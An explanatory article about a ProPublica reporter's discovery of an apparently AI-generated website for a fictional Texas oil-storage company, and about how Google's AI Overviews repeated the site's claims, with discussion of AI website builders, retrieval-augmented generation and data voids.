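# The ProPublica reporter, Google's AI answers and a fictional company website

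## What the ProPublica reporter found

An AI Overview is a summary that Google shows above its ordinary results for some searches. A language model writes it, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to an input. According to a company statement that 9to5Google quoted, Google customized the model for these summaries and connected it to the systems that find relevant pages in its search index, its stored record of the web pages it has visited. AI Overviews now appear in well over a hundred countries and territories. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that users cannot turn the feature off, that they can apply a filter after searching to see plain links, and that the summaries "can and will make mistakes".

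On 2 July 2026 Justin Elliott, a reporter at the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, described some of those mistakes in detail in *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026). He had come across a website that presented an obscure Texas company as a multinational oil-storage business. The company exists on paper, but the business appears to be fictional. AI Overviews repeated claims from the website as fact, and the website itself briefly made Elliott doubt an investigation that he and two colleagues were about to publish. The reporters realized the website was misleading before they published.

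### A last check before publication

The investigation concerned John Calce, chief executive of America First Refining, and his startup's plan to build an oil refinery at the Port of Brownsville on the Texas Gulf Coast. *An Indian Billionaire Was Targeted by Trump* (Kaplan, Elliott and Mierjeski, 2026) reported on 9 June that Donald Trump Jr., the US president's son, had secretly acquired a stake in the startup, and that the startup later announced an investment of at least $100 million from Reliance Industries, Indian billionaire Mukesh Ambani's company.

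The reporters spent weeks reading old lawsuits, property records and corporate registry filings about Calce. They found a little-known serial entrepreneur who, before that deal, had tried for about a decade to finance one refinery without success. The company estimated that the plant would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. At one point, eight other firms were suing Calce's companies at once. Calce denied wrongdoing in the suits against him that ProPublica reviewed, all of which were settled or dropped. The startup laid off workers in 2025, and by the end of that year port officials thought the project looked dead. A spokesperson for America First Refining said the June story made false claims but declined to specify which ones.

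Shortly before publication, the team looked into Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a separate company that Calce had incorporated. This was a routine check to make sure they had missed nothing.

Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals is a limited liability company (LLC), a legal entity created by filing a form with a US state. Registration does not prove that an LLC does any business. The instructions to the Texas Secretary of State's *Form 205* illustrate how little information a founder has to supply. The form requires a name distinguishable from those already on the state's records, an agent with a street address in Texas where legal papers can be served, the name and address of at least one manager or member, a mailing address and a signature. The fee is $300. The company's stated purpose can be entirely general, and there is no field for premises, staff or customers. Knowingly filing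 a materially false form is a crime, but the form requires almost no information about the business itself. The reporters therefore could not tell from the registration whether the company had hundreds of employees or none.

### The company on the website

Then Elliott opened the company's website and felt "a brief flash of panic". The front page had a large photograph of an energy site on the water, with the words "Strategic Oil Hubs Worldwide" across it. The text below described a bulk oil storage network running from Houston to Rotterdam, Jurong in Singapore and Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates. According to the website, the company had more than 850 employees and could hold 28 million barrels of oil at six hubs.

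The company's website also had a leadership page that listed four executives and their credentials, including Sarah Jenkins, David Chen and Dr. Sofia Rossi. According to the page, Jenkins, the chief executive, had more than 20 years of experience at major energy firms. Chen, the chief technology officer, had built the company's inventory portal and introduced AI systems to predict when equipment would need maintenance. Rossi, vice president for sustainability, had led a program that prepared the company's facilities for biofuels and hydrogen. The site also had a company history, job postings and a diversity and inclusion policy. Such dull pages probably made the company more believable, since few people would expect anyone to write a diversity policy for a workforce that does not exist.

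None of this fitted what the reporters knew. A man with oil terminals on three continents would hardly have needed ten years to find backers for a single refinery, and layoffs at his startup would have been odd. If the website was right, the reporters had overlooked a major business owned by the man at the center of their story, and their description of him as a struggling promoter was wrong or badly incomplete. Critics of the investigation could easily have used such a mistake to dismiss the rest of it, including the parts about the president's son. Elliott's alarm was reasonable given what he had seen so far.

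### How the claims came apart

The reporters first searched Google for the executives and found no trace of Jenkins or Chen. That was strange for people with such careers, though not conclusive, and Elliott wondered at first whether the names were too common. So the team searched for Sofia Rossi, whose name was more distinctive, and again found nothing. The site's links to the executives' LinkedIn profiles were dead.

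People who have spent decades at large energy firms are usually mentioned somewhere, if only in a press release or a conference program. Any one of these results might have had an innocent explanation, such as a broken link or an executive with little presence online, but it is hard to see how a whole leadership team could have gone unmentioned.

The reporters searched for the company's Texas phone numbers and found them listed elsewhere for an OB-GYN office, a taxi service in the Dallas area and a Houston caterer that sells baklava. When they called, the lines were dead, as were the numbers given for facilities in the Netherlands, Singapore and China. Dead numbers are much harder to explain away than a missing LinkedIn profile, because customers who store oil with a company have to be able to reach it. By then, Elliott wrote, the team had begun to suspect that the company did not exist,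 at least as its website described it.

Next, the reporter looked at the site's source code, the text from which a browser builds the page. It contained a message about a feature that nobody had built yet, which said "You can request it in your next prompt!" A prompt is the instruction that a person types to an AI system, so the message made sense only as a leftover from a conversation with software that had been generating the site. The domain registration also suggested that the site was made with AI. The address was registered in 2026 through Hostinger, a company that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

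The note in the code does not prove that any of the terminals is imaginary, because a real company can also use an AI tool to make its website, and plenty presumably do. It does explain how so much plausible corporate prose could exist about a company that had left no other trace. The age of the address is slightly stronger evidence. A business with hundreds of staff and a page about its own global history would normally have had a website before 2026, although companies do sometimes move to a new address. The July article links to archived copies of the site from 16 April, so the site had been online for at least almost eight weeks when the investigation came out.

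Elliott called the registration record an "(apparent)" answer and wrote that everything on the site "appears to be fictional". His caution is right, because most of the evidence consists of things the reporters looked for and didn't find. He describes no inquiry with port authorities in Rotterdam or Singapore, which might have settled the matter. Still, for the site to be truthful, a company with 850 employees would have to have no executives the reporters could find and no working telephone among the numbers they tried.

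### Two questions put to Google

Elliott published screenshots of two Google searches that returned AI Overviews. In the first, he or a colleague asked "what is Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals" and got a long AI Overview. Elliott does not quote it in his text, but he writes that it seemed to confirm the company's credentials.

The second search concerned an award that the company, according to its website, had won. Here the query consisted of the phrase "energy review", the word magazine and the phrase "Emerging Tech Award". Google again returned a long AI Overview, in which Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals figured among the "recent notable recipients", "recognized for their rapid expansion" in the oil and terminals sector. (Rapid expansion is a peculiar reason to give anyone a technology award, but a hurried reader could easily miss that.)

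The answer about the award is the more troubling of the two. Someone who searches for a company by name can expect to get roughly what the company has published about itself, but people look up an award to hear from whoever gave it. Elliott's query did not include the company's name, yet the answer named the company as though it appeared in a separate record of the award, so a search that looked like an independent check repeated the claim it was meant to test.

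Elliott found this more disturbing than the website. In his view, Google has released a feature that can absorb fabricated material indiscriminately and repeat it authoritatively. Two searches on obscure terms show that this can happen, but not how often. Google stressed in its reply to ProPublica that the search terms were uncommon.

Elliott writes that he had a moment of panic when he opened the company's website, and he attributes it to what he read there. He never writes that an AI Overview persuaded him of anything, although the headline suggests that he asked Google about the company and almost believed a false answer. Google's ordinary search helped expose the site, since the team first noticed that the executives were missing when it looked for them on Google.

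Elliott also doesn't say when during the checking he and his colleagues made the two searches that produced AI Overviews. He mentions them after the domain registration, but he may have arranged his material by theme rather than chronologically. The timing affects how much influence to attribute to the answers. If the reporters saw them in the first minutes, while still wondering whether they had been wrong, the answers would have looked like a second source and made the doubt worse. By the time they had found the phone lines dead, the reporters already had good reason to distrust the site, so if they searched after that, they learned something about Google from the answers.

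### What ProPublica published about the company

ProPublica's June investigation covered all of this in one paragraph. It reported that a website for another Calce company had gone live earlier in the year, with claims of oil terminals in places like the Netherlands and Singapore, more than 850 employees and a team of experienced energy executives. The reporters could find no evidence that the executives were real people or that the terminals existed. They also mentioned the caterer, the taxi service and the OB-GYN office, and noted that the phone numbers did not work.

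That paragraph opens with a sentence about "grandiose claims" by Calce and his team, and a reader in June could easily have concluded that they had made the website. Elliott's July article doesn't suggest this. He wrote that ProPublica did not know what the site was for, and he left open who had made it. Readers of the June investigation learned that the company's website was probably fiction, but the paragraph did not mention AI Overviews, so they didn't learn until July that Google had been vouching for it.

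## How the fictional website was made, and what is known of its maker

An AI website builder generates a complete website from a short description. Older website builders supplied templates with gaps for the customer's own words. AI builders also write the headlines and copy, according to Hostinger's product page, *Launch your idea in an afternoon*. This difference probably accounts for much of what Elliott saw. A leadership page on an old template stayed empty or full of obvious filler until somebody typed in names, whereas a language model can fill it with made-up people.

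### From a prompt to a company

Hostinger describes the process in a guide from November 2026. A customer opens the dashboard, answers some setup questions and chooses to build by chatting. The customer can pick a domain (the site's web address) or continue without one, in which case Hostinger provides a temporary address based on the first prompt. The customer then describes the site they want. The software writes the code, arranges the files and shows a preview, and the customer asks for changes in further messages or edits the text by hand. By default, the software uses Node.js for the part of the site that runs on a server, and React and Vite for the pages that visitors see. Professional developers use the same tools, so the technology would not make the site look amateurish to a visitor. The site goes live when the customer clicks "Publish".

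The software can produce a site like this from very few facts. Elliott does not know what the maker of the Brownsville site typed. One sentence with the company's name, its trade and a few port cities might have been enough, or the maker might have specified 850 employees and a capacity of 28 million barrels. The finished pages would look the same either way. Language models continue a text with whatever would plausibly come next, and a page about a large oil-storage firm plausibly includes a headcount, a capacity figure and a vice president for sustainability. Hostinger warns in its technical notes that the same prompt can produce different results and that the software sometimes makes more changes than the customer requested. It may have added the diversity policy without being asked. Hostinger also acknowledges, in an article about its editing tools, that AI can hallucinate, or produce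 false material that has no basis.

All About Cookies' *Hostinger Horizons Review 2026* gives some idea of the effort involved. In January of the year the site appeared, its reviewer tested Horizons, then Hostinger's conversational builder, by giving it an 870-word description of a booking app for dog-sitters. Horizons asked two questions and, after the reviewer connected an outside database, produced a first version in about ten minutes. The reviewer gave up after 68 prompts because the features that relied on the database kept failing, but still recommended Horizons for simple websites, and a corporate brochure site that only has to look right is among the simplest.

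Hostinger's November guide also has a checklist of eight steps for a newly built site, and the first is "Replace example content". The customer can skip this step, but if they agree to it, the software searches the site for placeholder phone numbers, email addresses, opening hours and social media links, and prompts them for the real ones. The Brownsville site had problems with three of these four kinds of detail: it listed other businesses' phone numbers, its LinkedIn links were dead, and Elliott's emails to its press address bounced.

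The match is suggestive, but it does not show how this site was made. The guide dates from at least half a year after someone built the site, so the checklist may not have existed at the time. A person inventing a company would also have had to invent phone numbers. The checklist does show that Hostinger expects its builder to make up contact details routinely and relies on the customer to correct them.

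The builder also prepares a site for search engines. When Elliott looked at Hostinger's homepage, it carried the slogan "Appear on Google and AI search automatically." The software generates a sitemap, a list of a site's pages that helps search engines find them. The help pages for Horizons also cover settings for AI search, which Hostinger applies through llms.txt, a plain-text guide to a site for AI systems. Hostinger advertises all this as requiring "no manual setup", and a customer who never thinks about search engines will still publish a site that is ready for them. However, Hostinger cannot guarantee that the site will appear on Google, as its slogan claims, because it does not control what Google puts in its search index.

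### The note in the code

The message left in the source code, which begins "This feature isn't implemented yet, but don't worry!", is most likely a placeholder for a function. A model that designs a site for a big company will include buttons for things such companies offer, such as a client login or a job application form, and each button needs code to run when a visitor clicks it. If the customer has not yet asked for the function itself, the model can attach a message instead. The message is meant for the person building the site, who would see it while testing the buttons, but it stays in the code after publication unless somebody removes it.

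Elliott does not name the product that wrote the message, but Hostinger's Horizons is the most likely candidate. Customers built a site in Horizons through a series of prompts, which fits the message's invitation to use the "next prompt". Hostinger's older Website Builder generated a site from one description and then gave the customer a visual editor. (Hostinger has since combined the two in its AI Builder.) This is an inference from the wording, and other companies also sell conversational builders, but the domain registration makes Hostinger's the obvious guess. If it is right, the maker may have paid more than the $2.99 a month that Elliott quotes. In January, Horizons cost from $6.99 a month, with a free trial of five prompts.

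The note suggests that the site was made with a prompt-based tool, and it shows that the maker left at least one feature unfinished. It does not identify the maker or show which of the site's claims came from the maker rather than the software.

### Names and invented staff

Language models tend to reuse names, so the executives' names might be another clue. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine versions of Anthropic's Claude, ten of OpenAI's GPT and one of Google's Gemini to invent experts, in sets of 30 prompts. One version of Claude used "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of its answers when the prompt called for a single expert, and often paired her with a "Marcus Chen" when the prompt called for two. Gemini's most common name, "Aris Thorne", reached 93%. "Sarah Chen" was less common, at 13% or below in every version of Claude, but familiar enough that one writer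 the paper cites advises people to ban "Chen, Marcus, and Sarah" from their prompts.

Sarah Jenkins and David Chen could be that stock name split in two. But Brzozowski and Chung tracked neither name, nor Sofia Rossi, and their prompts mostly asked for scientists and scholars rather than oil executives. Sarah and Chen are also very common names, and a person inventing a leadership team might well choose them without a model's help. Favorite names vary with the model and the kind of text, and which model wrote the Brownsville site is unknown. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the most repetitive models used their top names 30 to 75 times each before a countermeasure and 3 to 13 times after it, but the typical names there, such as Elara, are fantasy-novel names. The Brownsville names are compatible with machine authorship but add very little to the evidence from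 the note in the code.

The websites Brzozowski and Chung found are the more useful part of their work. A Toronto therapy clinic listed Sarah Chen, Amara Okonkwo and Elena Vasquez among its staff, with portraits loaded directly from a stock photo library. A health technology startup listed Elena Vasquez as its research lead. A digital agency displayed praise from Marcus Chen and Elena Vasquez, supposedly executives at client companies, with faces taken from a service that supplies fake user profiles. The researchers found no real person with any of these names in the job described. Because they found the sites by searching for the names, their examples do not show how common such pages are.

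Some of these people may have ended up on websites without anyone meaning to deceive. Brzozowski and Chung also found the same sort of names, next to stock photographs, in two ready-made website templates. A business owner who uses such a template and forgets to replace the sample text will publish testimonials from customers who do not exist. An invented person on a company's website is therefore a reason to doubt the company, but is far from proof of fraud.

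In other cases, an innocent explanation is much less plausible. Brzozowski and Chung describe two websites that pose as scientific journals, one of them using the serial number of a genuine Chinese journal. They also found 1,655 papers attributed to these journals on Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. The papers had publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but 99% of their digital identifiers were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Whoever did this combined a genuine identifier with invented content, as did the maker of the Brownsville site, who used the name of a properly registered LLC.

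### The attorney's letter

Elliott asked Calce about the site while preparing his July article, and an attorney for America First Refining replied. The attorney sent ProPublica a letter dated 24 June, which had gone to Hostinger and to several email addresses listed on the site. In it, the attorney demanded that America First's office address be removed from the site and wrote that the company "has no connection or affiliation" with the site and had not authorized the use of its address.

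The attorney wrote the letter on behalf of America First Refining, which Calce runs. In the two sentences that Elliott quotes, the attorney does not write on behalf of Calce himself or Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, the LLC whose name the site used, and does not complain about the use of the LLC's name or about the imaginary executives. These omissions may not be significant, because a company's lawyer writes about that company's interests and Elliott quotes so little of the letter.

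America First Refining had an obvious interest in distancing itself from the site, so its denial cannot settle the question. But the attorney sent the denial to Hostinger, which could check it against its own account records. That would have been a foolish risk if the company secretly held the account, so it counts modestly in favor of the denial.

ProPublica's June article still lists the website among Calce's claims and mentions neither the denial nor Elliott's later uncertainty. A copy of Kaplan and colleagues' page saved on 7 November 2026 gives 12 June as the date it was last modified, twelve days before the attorney's letter. Adding a short note to the article would be fairer to Calce.

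The letter also reveals that the site displayed America First's real office address. A language model might invent a plausible Texas street for a fictional oil company, but it would be unlikely to produce by chance the office address of another company run by the man who had incorporated the LLC. Either the maker supplied the address or the software looked it up. The address need not have come from an insider. ProPublica obtained the LLC's formation filing and posted it online, and if the mailing address on it is the America First office, anyone could have copied it from there.

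### Elliott's three explanations

Elliott ends his article with three possibilities. A malicious stranger may have found the LLC's records and built a website. Someone may have put a test site online by mistake. Or the site may have been designed to convince a particular reader that it was real. The first and third could both be true.

The timing is consistent with a stranger having made the website, but doesn't prove it. President Trump announced the Brownsville refinery on 10 March and called it a $300 billion deal, as Texas Public Radio's *New South Texas refinery could bring jobs — and environmental risks* (2026) reported two days later. The earliest copy of the website that Elliott links to dates from 16 April. In those five weeks, many people had a reason to look up Calce's companies and could have found his LLC. But Elliott reports only that the domain dates from 2026. If somebody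 registered it in January or February, publicity from the announcement cannot explain it. Registration records normally include the exact day, so this should be easy to check.

Malice makes less sense as a motive. Elliott does not report that Calce's name appeared on the site, and crediting his company with terminals on three continents would be an odd way to attack him. The site could have been a trap for journalists only if its maker expected them to look into this one obscure LLC. A stranger might also have had a more ordinary motive, such as hoping to sell the website to the company.

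The theory that the site was a test best explains its unfinished state. Somebody who was only trying out a builder would have had no reason to replace the phone numbers, set up a press mailbox or finish the missing feature. The site had its own domain, brownsvilleenergyterminals.com, instead of a temporary Hostinger address, but this is weak evidence against a test because Hostinger now offers a choice of domain before the first prompt and includes a free one with plans of a year or longer. Accidental publication is harder to explain, because Hostinger's current builder makes nothing public until the owner chooses to publish. It is more believable that somebody published the site on purpose, perhaps to see it on a phone or show it to a colleague, and did not expect Google to pick it up.

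Even so, the site was online by mid-April and apparently still up on 24 June, when the attorney demanded changes to it. That was fifteen days after the June article had cast doubt on its claims. Anyone testing a website for a real business would have wanted it gone by then, so the mistake theory works only if the maker had forgotten the site or missed the news. It also doesn't explain why anyone would have chosen this LLC, and America First's address, for a test.

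That choice would make sense if the site was meant to convince someone. A cautious customer or lender who looked up the name in the Texas registry would have found a real company, and the award and long corporate history would have made the site more convincing. A phone call would have exposed the site, but that might not have mattered if the person behind the deception dealt with the target directly and used the website only as a reference. The press address did not work, but the attorney wrote to several other addresses on the site, and Elliott does not report what happened to those messages.

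False information of this kind has allegedly been used for fraud. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes a criminal case from the same summer, in which the FBI alleged that an Oregon man used Google's AI Overviews to pass himself off as a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. That case involved a false personal identity rather than a false company. Elliott does not report that anyone lost money to the Brownsville site, or believed in it for longer than he did.

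Whoever started the site, and for whatever reason, it now looks more like an abandoned project than an ongoing deception. The contact details do not work, the feature remains unfinished, and the maker seems indifferent to the June article. The site may still have served some purpose earlier in the spring.

Hostinger may be able to answer the question. It suspended the site's account after ProPublica's inquiry, but did not name the account holder in the statement that Elliott quotes. Its current website builder saves a customer's prompts and the software's replies. If the tool that made the Brownsville site did the same, the log would show whether somebody asked for a fictitious multinational with 850 employees or typed a single line and accepted the result. The log may not last, because Hostinger permanently deletes a project's data once the customer's hosting plan has lapsed and been canceled.

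## How Google turns web pages into an AI Overview

Before claims from the Brownsville site could appear in Google's answers, Google's software had to find the pages, store them, select them for a search and pass text from them to a language model. Google has described these stages in general terms, most fully in a November 2026 document reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. That document appeared months after Elliott's searches, but Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes the same basic design, so the later document is a fair guide to how Search worked when he used it.

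### Getting into the index

Google's crawlers are programs that find and fetch public web pages by following links and reading sitemaps. Google adds these pages to its search index, along with signals about their topics and freshness. In its guide to generative AI features, Google tells site owners that it can process pages built with JavaScript as long as nothing blocks the crawler, so the tools Hostinger's builder uses by default would have been no obstacle. Google also advises owners not to bother with llms.txt files, which its search engine does not use. Hostinger's settings for AI search therefore probably did not help the Brownsville site on Google, though a sitemap may have.

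To be eligible for AI Overviews, a page must be in Google's index and able to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a result's title. In 2026 Google added the condition that the site's settings in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, must allow it to be included in generative AI features. Sites are included by default, according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. Opting out removes a site's text and links from AI Overviews, generally within a few days, and doesn't affect its ranking in ordinary results.

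Google announced this setting on 3 June, tried it first with some site owners in the UK and had rolled it out worldwide by 31 August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026). It reached accounts outside the UK only in July, too late to affect the Brownsville site. The setting is meant for publishers who object to Google's use of their work. It does not filter out bad pages, and it could make answers slightly worse if mainly careful publishers use it.

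None of these requirements tests whether a company's statements about itself are true. A firm that invents a figure of 850 employees is as eligible as one that reports its real headcount. On 1 October 2026, Google began advising site owners to fact-check all AI-generated text by hand before publishing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*. It later added a line about factual errors to its guide. This advice does not help when the publisher invented the facts or does not care whether they are true. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Guidance On AI SEO With More Actionable Advice* points out that Google does not say its own systems check facts.

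Google can't reasonably be expected to verify the headcount of every company on the web, and ordinary search never did. But in ordinary search, people read the headcount on the company's own page, where they can see who is making the claim.

### Deciding whether to answer

For each search, Google's systems decide whether to show an AI Overview. In its 2025 description, Google gave two conditions: the summary should add something to the ordinary results, and Google should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It tries not to show AI Overviews on dangerous or explicit topics and may leave them out for breaking news. It had also made changes to limit them in data voids, searches for which little or no reliable material exists.

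Google has not published how confident its systems have to be. The threshold does not seem high, since AI Overviews appear on more than 80% of searches, including some with typos and some with no ordinary results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). The decision may not be final, because Google runs further checks after the answer is generated.

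### Finding the pages

The model may turn the user's question into several related searches and run them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model also searches for "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". In a podcast that Search Engine Journal transcribed, Nikola Todorovic, a director of software engineering at Google Search, described AI Overviews as normal search "with perhaps a few fan outs". Google has not disclosed how many extra searches it runs.

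Google's ordinary ranking systems handle all of these searches, a stage Todorovic called "the old school". They produce an ordered list of pages with titles and snippets, and Google then checks that the top results are relevant to the question. Relevance is a poor test of whether a company's website is accurate, because pages headed "Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals" are highly relevant to a question about that company even if what they say is false.

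### Writing the answer

A customized version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then writes the summary from the pages that the ranking systems found. Fetching documents and having a language model write an answer from them is called retrieval-augmented generation. Google also calls it grounding. According to the November document, the model receives snippets from the ranked results. Todorovic said it can also use titles and further context from the pages.

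Grounding exists because language models are unreliable when they write from memory. A model given relevant passages can base its answer on them instead, and can include events that happened after its training ended. But it also follows the passages when they are false.

The rewriting can also drop the attribution. Readers generally understand that a claim on a company's website is the company promoting itself. When a summary repeats the claim without a phrase such as "according to its website", it reads as a statement of fact. The sentence Elliott quotes about the award has no such phrase.

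### Choosing links and checking the result

Google adds links to pages that support the information in the answer. When choosing links, its systems weigh relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources, so the links shown may not include everything the model used.

In February 2026, the French search consultancy RESONEO (2026) could use data that Google sent to the browser to reconstruct the full list of pages behind an AI Overview, including pages that Google did not display. By July, Google had stopped sending the fields needed for this, and the addresses still in the data exactly matched the visible links.

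Google runs two kinds of automated check before showing an answer. It can withhold an answer that poses a safety risk, breaks its policies or lacks "reliable consensus", for example on medical or financial topics or on breaking news with little coverage. It also checks whether the answer's claims are supported by web results, data feeds and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and organizations. A claim counts as supported if the linked pages back it up, even if it is false.

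### The search for the company

ProPublica published the search query, "what is Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals", and a screenshot of Google's answer. There is no public record of the steps in between, which can only be inferred from Google's general descriptions of how AI Overviews work. Some of these inferences are much safer than others.

Google had almost certainly indexed the website. The answers contained claims about the company that Elliott found on the site, and he mentions no other page that carried them. Another site might have copied the material, but the claims would still have reached the answers through Google's index. The model is very unlikely to have learned them in training, because Google made Gemini 3 the default model for AI Overviews in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, and somebody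 registered the website's address that same year.

The screenshot shows that Google answered the question, but not why. A plain question beginning with "what is" suits AI Overviews well. In May 2026 Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, told The Verge that natural-language questions would "reliably" bring up an AI Overview. TechYes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026) reposted the article.

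It is unknown whether the model used query fan-out here. If it did, it might have run further searches about the company's terminals, capacity or executives. These would probably have led back to the same website, because nobody else had written about the executives. The ranking systems probably put the site at or near the top, since it matched the company's unusual name. The model then wrote its answer, accompanied by links that Elliott does not name in his text. Google has not said whether the final checks passed the answer or did not run.

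### The search for the award

The award search, by contrast, began with two phrases in quotation marks. Google restricts such a search to pages containing those exact words, which helps explain how the company came up even though Elliott had not typed its name. If the company's website used both phrases, it would have been one of the few matches, perhaps the only one. This is an inference, but it assumes only that Google's systems worked as usual.

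The query also implies that the award exists. Elliott does not report whether a magazine called Energy Review gives one, and none of the stages Google describes would have checked. The ranking systems look for pages that match the words in the query, and the model summarizes them.

Google's systems have treated false premises as true in other cases. *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, from Straight Arrow News, describes its reporters' search for the meaning of "milk the thunder", a made-up phrase. They got an AI Overview with a link to an article that never mentions the phrase. The award answer may well have been better supported, because the company's website did claim the prize, and a reader who followed the link would have found the claim there.

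### What Google's safeguards could have caught

Google's spokesperson told ProPublica that AI Overviews are rooted in Google's core ranking systems. Those systems can push a fabricated page down when there are better pages to rank above it. They helped little in this case because the fictional company had no other coverage, and they favored its website because they are good at matching names and phrases.

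Google also uses spam detection, including an AI-based system called SpamBrain. In May 2026, it clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. These systems can catch mass-produced pages and attempts to manipulate rankings, but the Brownsville site was a single small corporate website with the usual kinds of pages. Software could have detected that other businesses were using the site's Texas phone numbers, but Google doesn't mention such a check in its descriptions of its safeguards.

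In principle, corroboration is the most promising safeguard. It should stop a model from adding details that no page contains, such as a seventh oil hub, but it cannot keep out the six hubs listed on the website if the website itself counts as support. Google writes that it checks answers against "a range of reliable sources". If that is literally true, both answers should have failed the check, because the only known source for their claims was a single unreliable website. The check may be looser than Google describes, or Google's systems may have classified the website as reliable. The check may also not have existed in this form yet, although Google was already promising in 2025 to show only information that high-quality results support. Google has not explained which of these happened.

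The best protection would have been to show no AI Overview, which was the right response to both searches. Google had adjusted its systems more than a year earlier to hold back AI Overviews on uncommon queries, but they appeared anyway. The rule about reliable consensus was less likely to help, because a question about an oil-storage company does not look like a medical query or a search for breaking news.

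Google also tests proposed changes to Search before making them. Todorovic described experiments in which human raters compare the current version with the proposed one on random user queries. This is a sensible way to improve millions of common searches, but a random sample will almost never include a query about an obscure Texas LLC.

### Search since May 2026

Elliott made his searches at about the time of a large redesign. On 6 May, Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google would put more links beside the sentences they support and show the name of a website or page when a desktop user points at a link. It would also highlight links from users' news subscriptions, preview forum and social media posts, and suggest further reading. The links beside sentences are the most useful change for a case like this one, because a reader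 who saw that the claim about the award came from the winner's own website would have had good reason to doubt it.

On 19 May, at its annual developer conference, Google announced the first redesign of its search box in more than 25 years, along with agents that keep looking for information in the background (PPC Land, 2026). The new box accepts images, files and videos as well as text, and expands for longer questions. Google also joined AI Overviews to AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, so users can ask follow-up questions about a summary, including a false one. According to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), the combined version went live worldwide that day on phones and computers.

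In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, from June 2026, Google reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, up from the more than one billion it reported in March 2025. Since 12 November, Google has used a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for the hardest questions in AI Overviews. It has not said which questions count as hard or which model answers the others.

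Google reports that Hydrogen makes up claims less than a fifth as often as an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Financial Express' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen replaces 3.8 Flash for free*. That is a big improvement, but Elliott encountered a different kind of error. The model that answered him apparently did not make up the award or the company's credentials, because both were already on the website. Hostinger has since taken the site down, so nobody can repeat his searches under the same conditions to see whether Hydrogen would do better.

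## Why a search with almost no sources repeated the website's claims

Hardly anyone had written about Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, so Google's systems had almost nothing to set against the company's own website. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term for such gaps, data voids, in May 2018. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, applied it to search terms for which relevant material is scarce, missing or "deeply problematic". (His co-author, the researcher danah boyd, writes her name in lower case.)

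Their first example also comes from Texas. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for Harrold-Oklaunion, a town of roughly 500 people. But the first page was mostly entries that services such as AccuWeather and Yellow Pages generate for every town in the country, plus a few news stories and court records. In February 2018 Bing received very few searches for the name, and most of those probably came from Golebiewski and boyd themselves. They concluded that anyone could get a new website about the town onto the first page fairly easily. The first page matters most because fewer than 3% of Bing searches led anyone to the second.

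An obscure company's name is an even clearer example. A town has weather, court cases and residents who might object to a false description, whereas an LLC that does no business leaves no trace beyond its filing. Its name is also likely to be unusual, because the state requires company names to be distinguishable. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* mentions that new brands tend to look for a unique web address and search term to occupy. The maker of the Brownsville site occupied a search term in the same way, whatever the purpose.

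Golebiewski and boyd warned that removing bad pages does not solve the problem, because new ones can take their place unless somebody publishes something better. Hostinger only reopened the data void when it suspended the site. Elliott's article, which names the company, has probably done more to fill it.

### Google's promise to hold back

When Google described its limits on AI Overviews in data voids in March 2025, it acknowledged that "uncommon or nonsensical searches" can bring up lower-quality information, and gave this as a reason not to answer them. In 2026 its spokesperson used the same weakness to explain a bad answer, telling ProPublica that for "uncommon search terms like these" there might be no high-quality information to match the query.

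The two failed searches do not strictly contradict Google's promise, which was to limit these answers rather than stop them. Google has not published how many the change prevented. Still, it did not explain in its reply why the change failed on two searches of exactly the kind it was meant for.

Part of the reason may be that data voids are hard to recognize. Software can easily count the pages that match a query, but a search for a real plumber in a small town may also match only a few. The award search should have been easier to detect because it was for two exact phrases that perhaps only one website contained.

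Google has struggled with this in ordinary search too. It used to place a banner above some results warning that they might not contain reliable information. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, in three rounds between October 2023 and September 2024. The reliability banner appeared on 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. The average quality score of the websites in the results barely changed, from 0.782 to 0.792. Using a model trained to recognize low-quality data voids, the researchers found 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked.

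Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google dropped the banner around August 2024. If so, it stopped warning people about unreliable results roughly seven months before it described its efforts to keep AI Overviews out of data voids.

### One confident document

A language model continues a text with whatever is likely to come next, and in a search that text includes the user's question and the retrieved passages. If a passage says a company has 850 employees and the user asks what the company is, the model becomes very likely to write "850 employees". Other passages, or something the model learned in training, might lead it to a different answer, but there was probably neither for Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Developers also train models to stay close to the passages, which is the right behavior for most searches.

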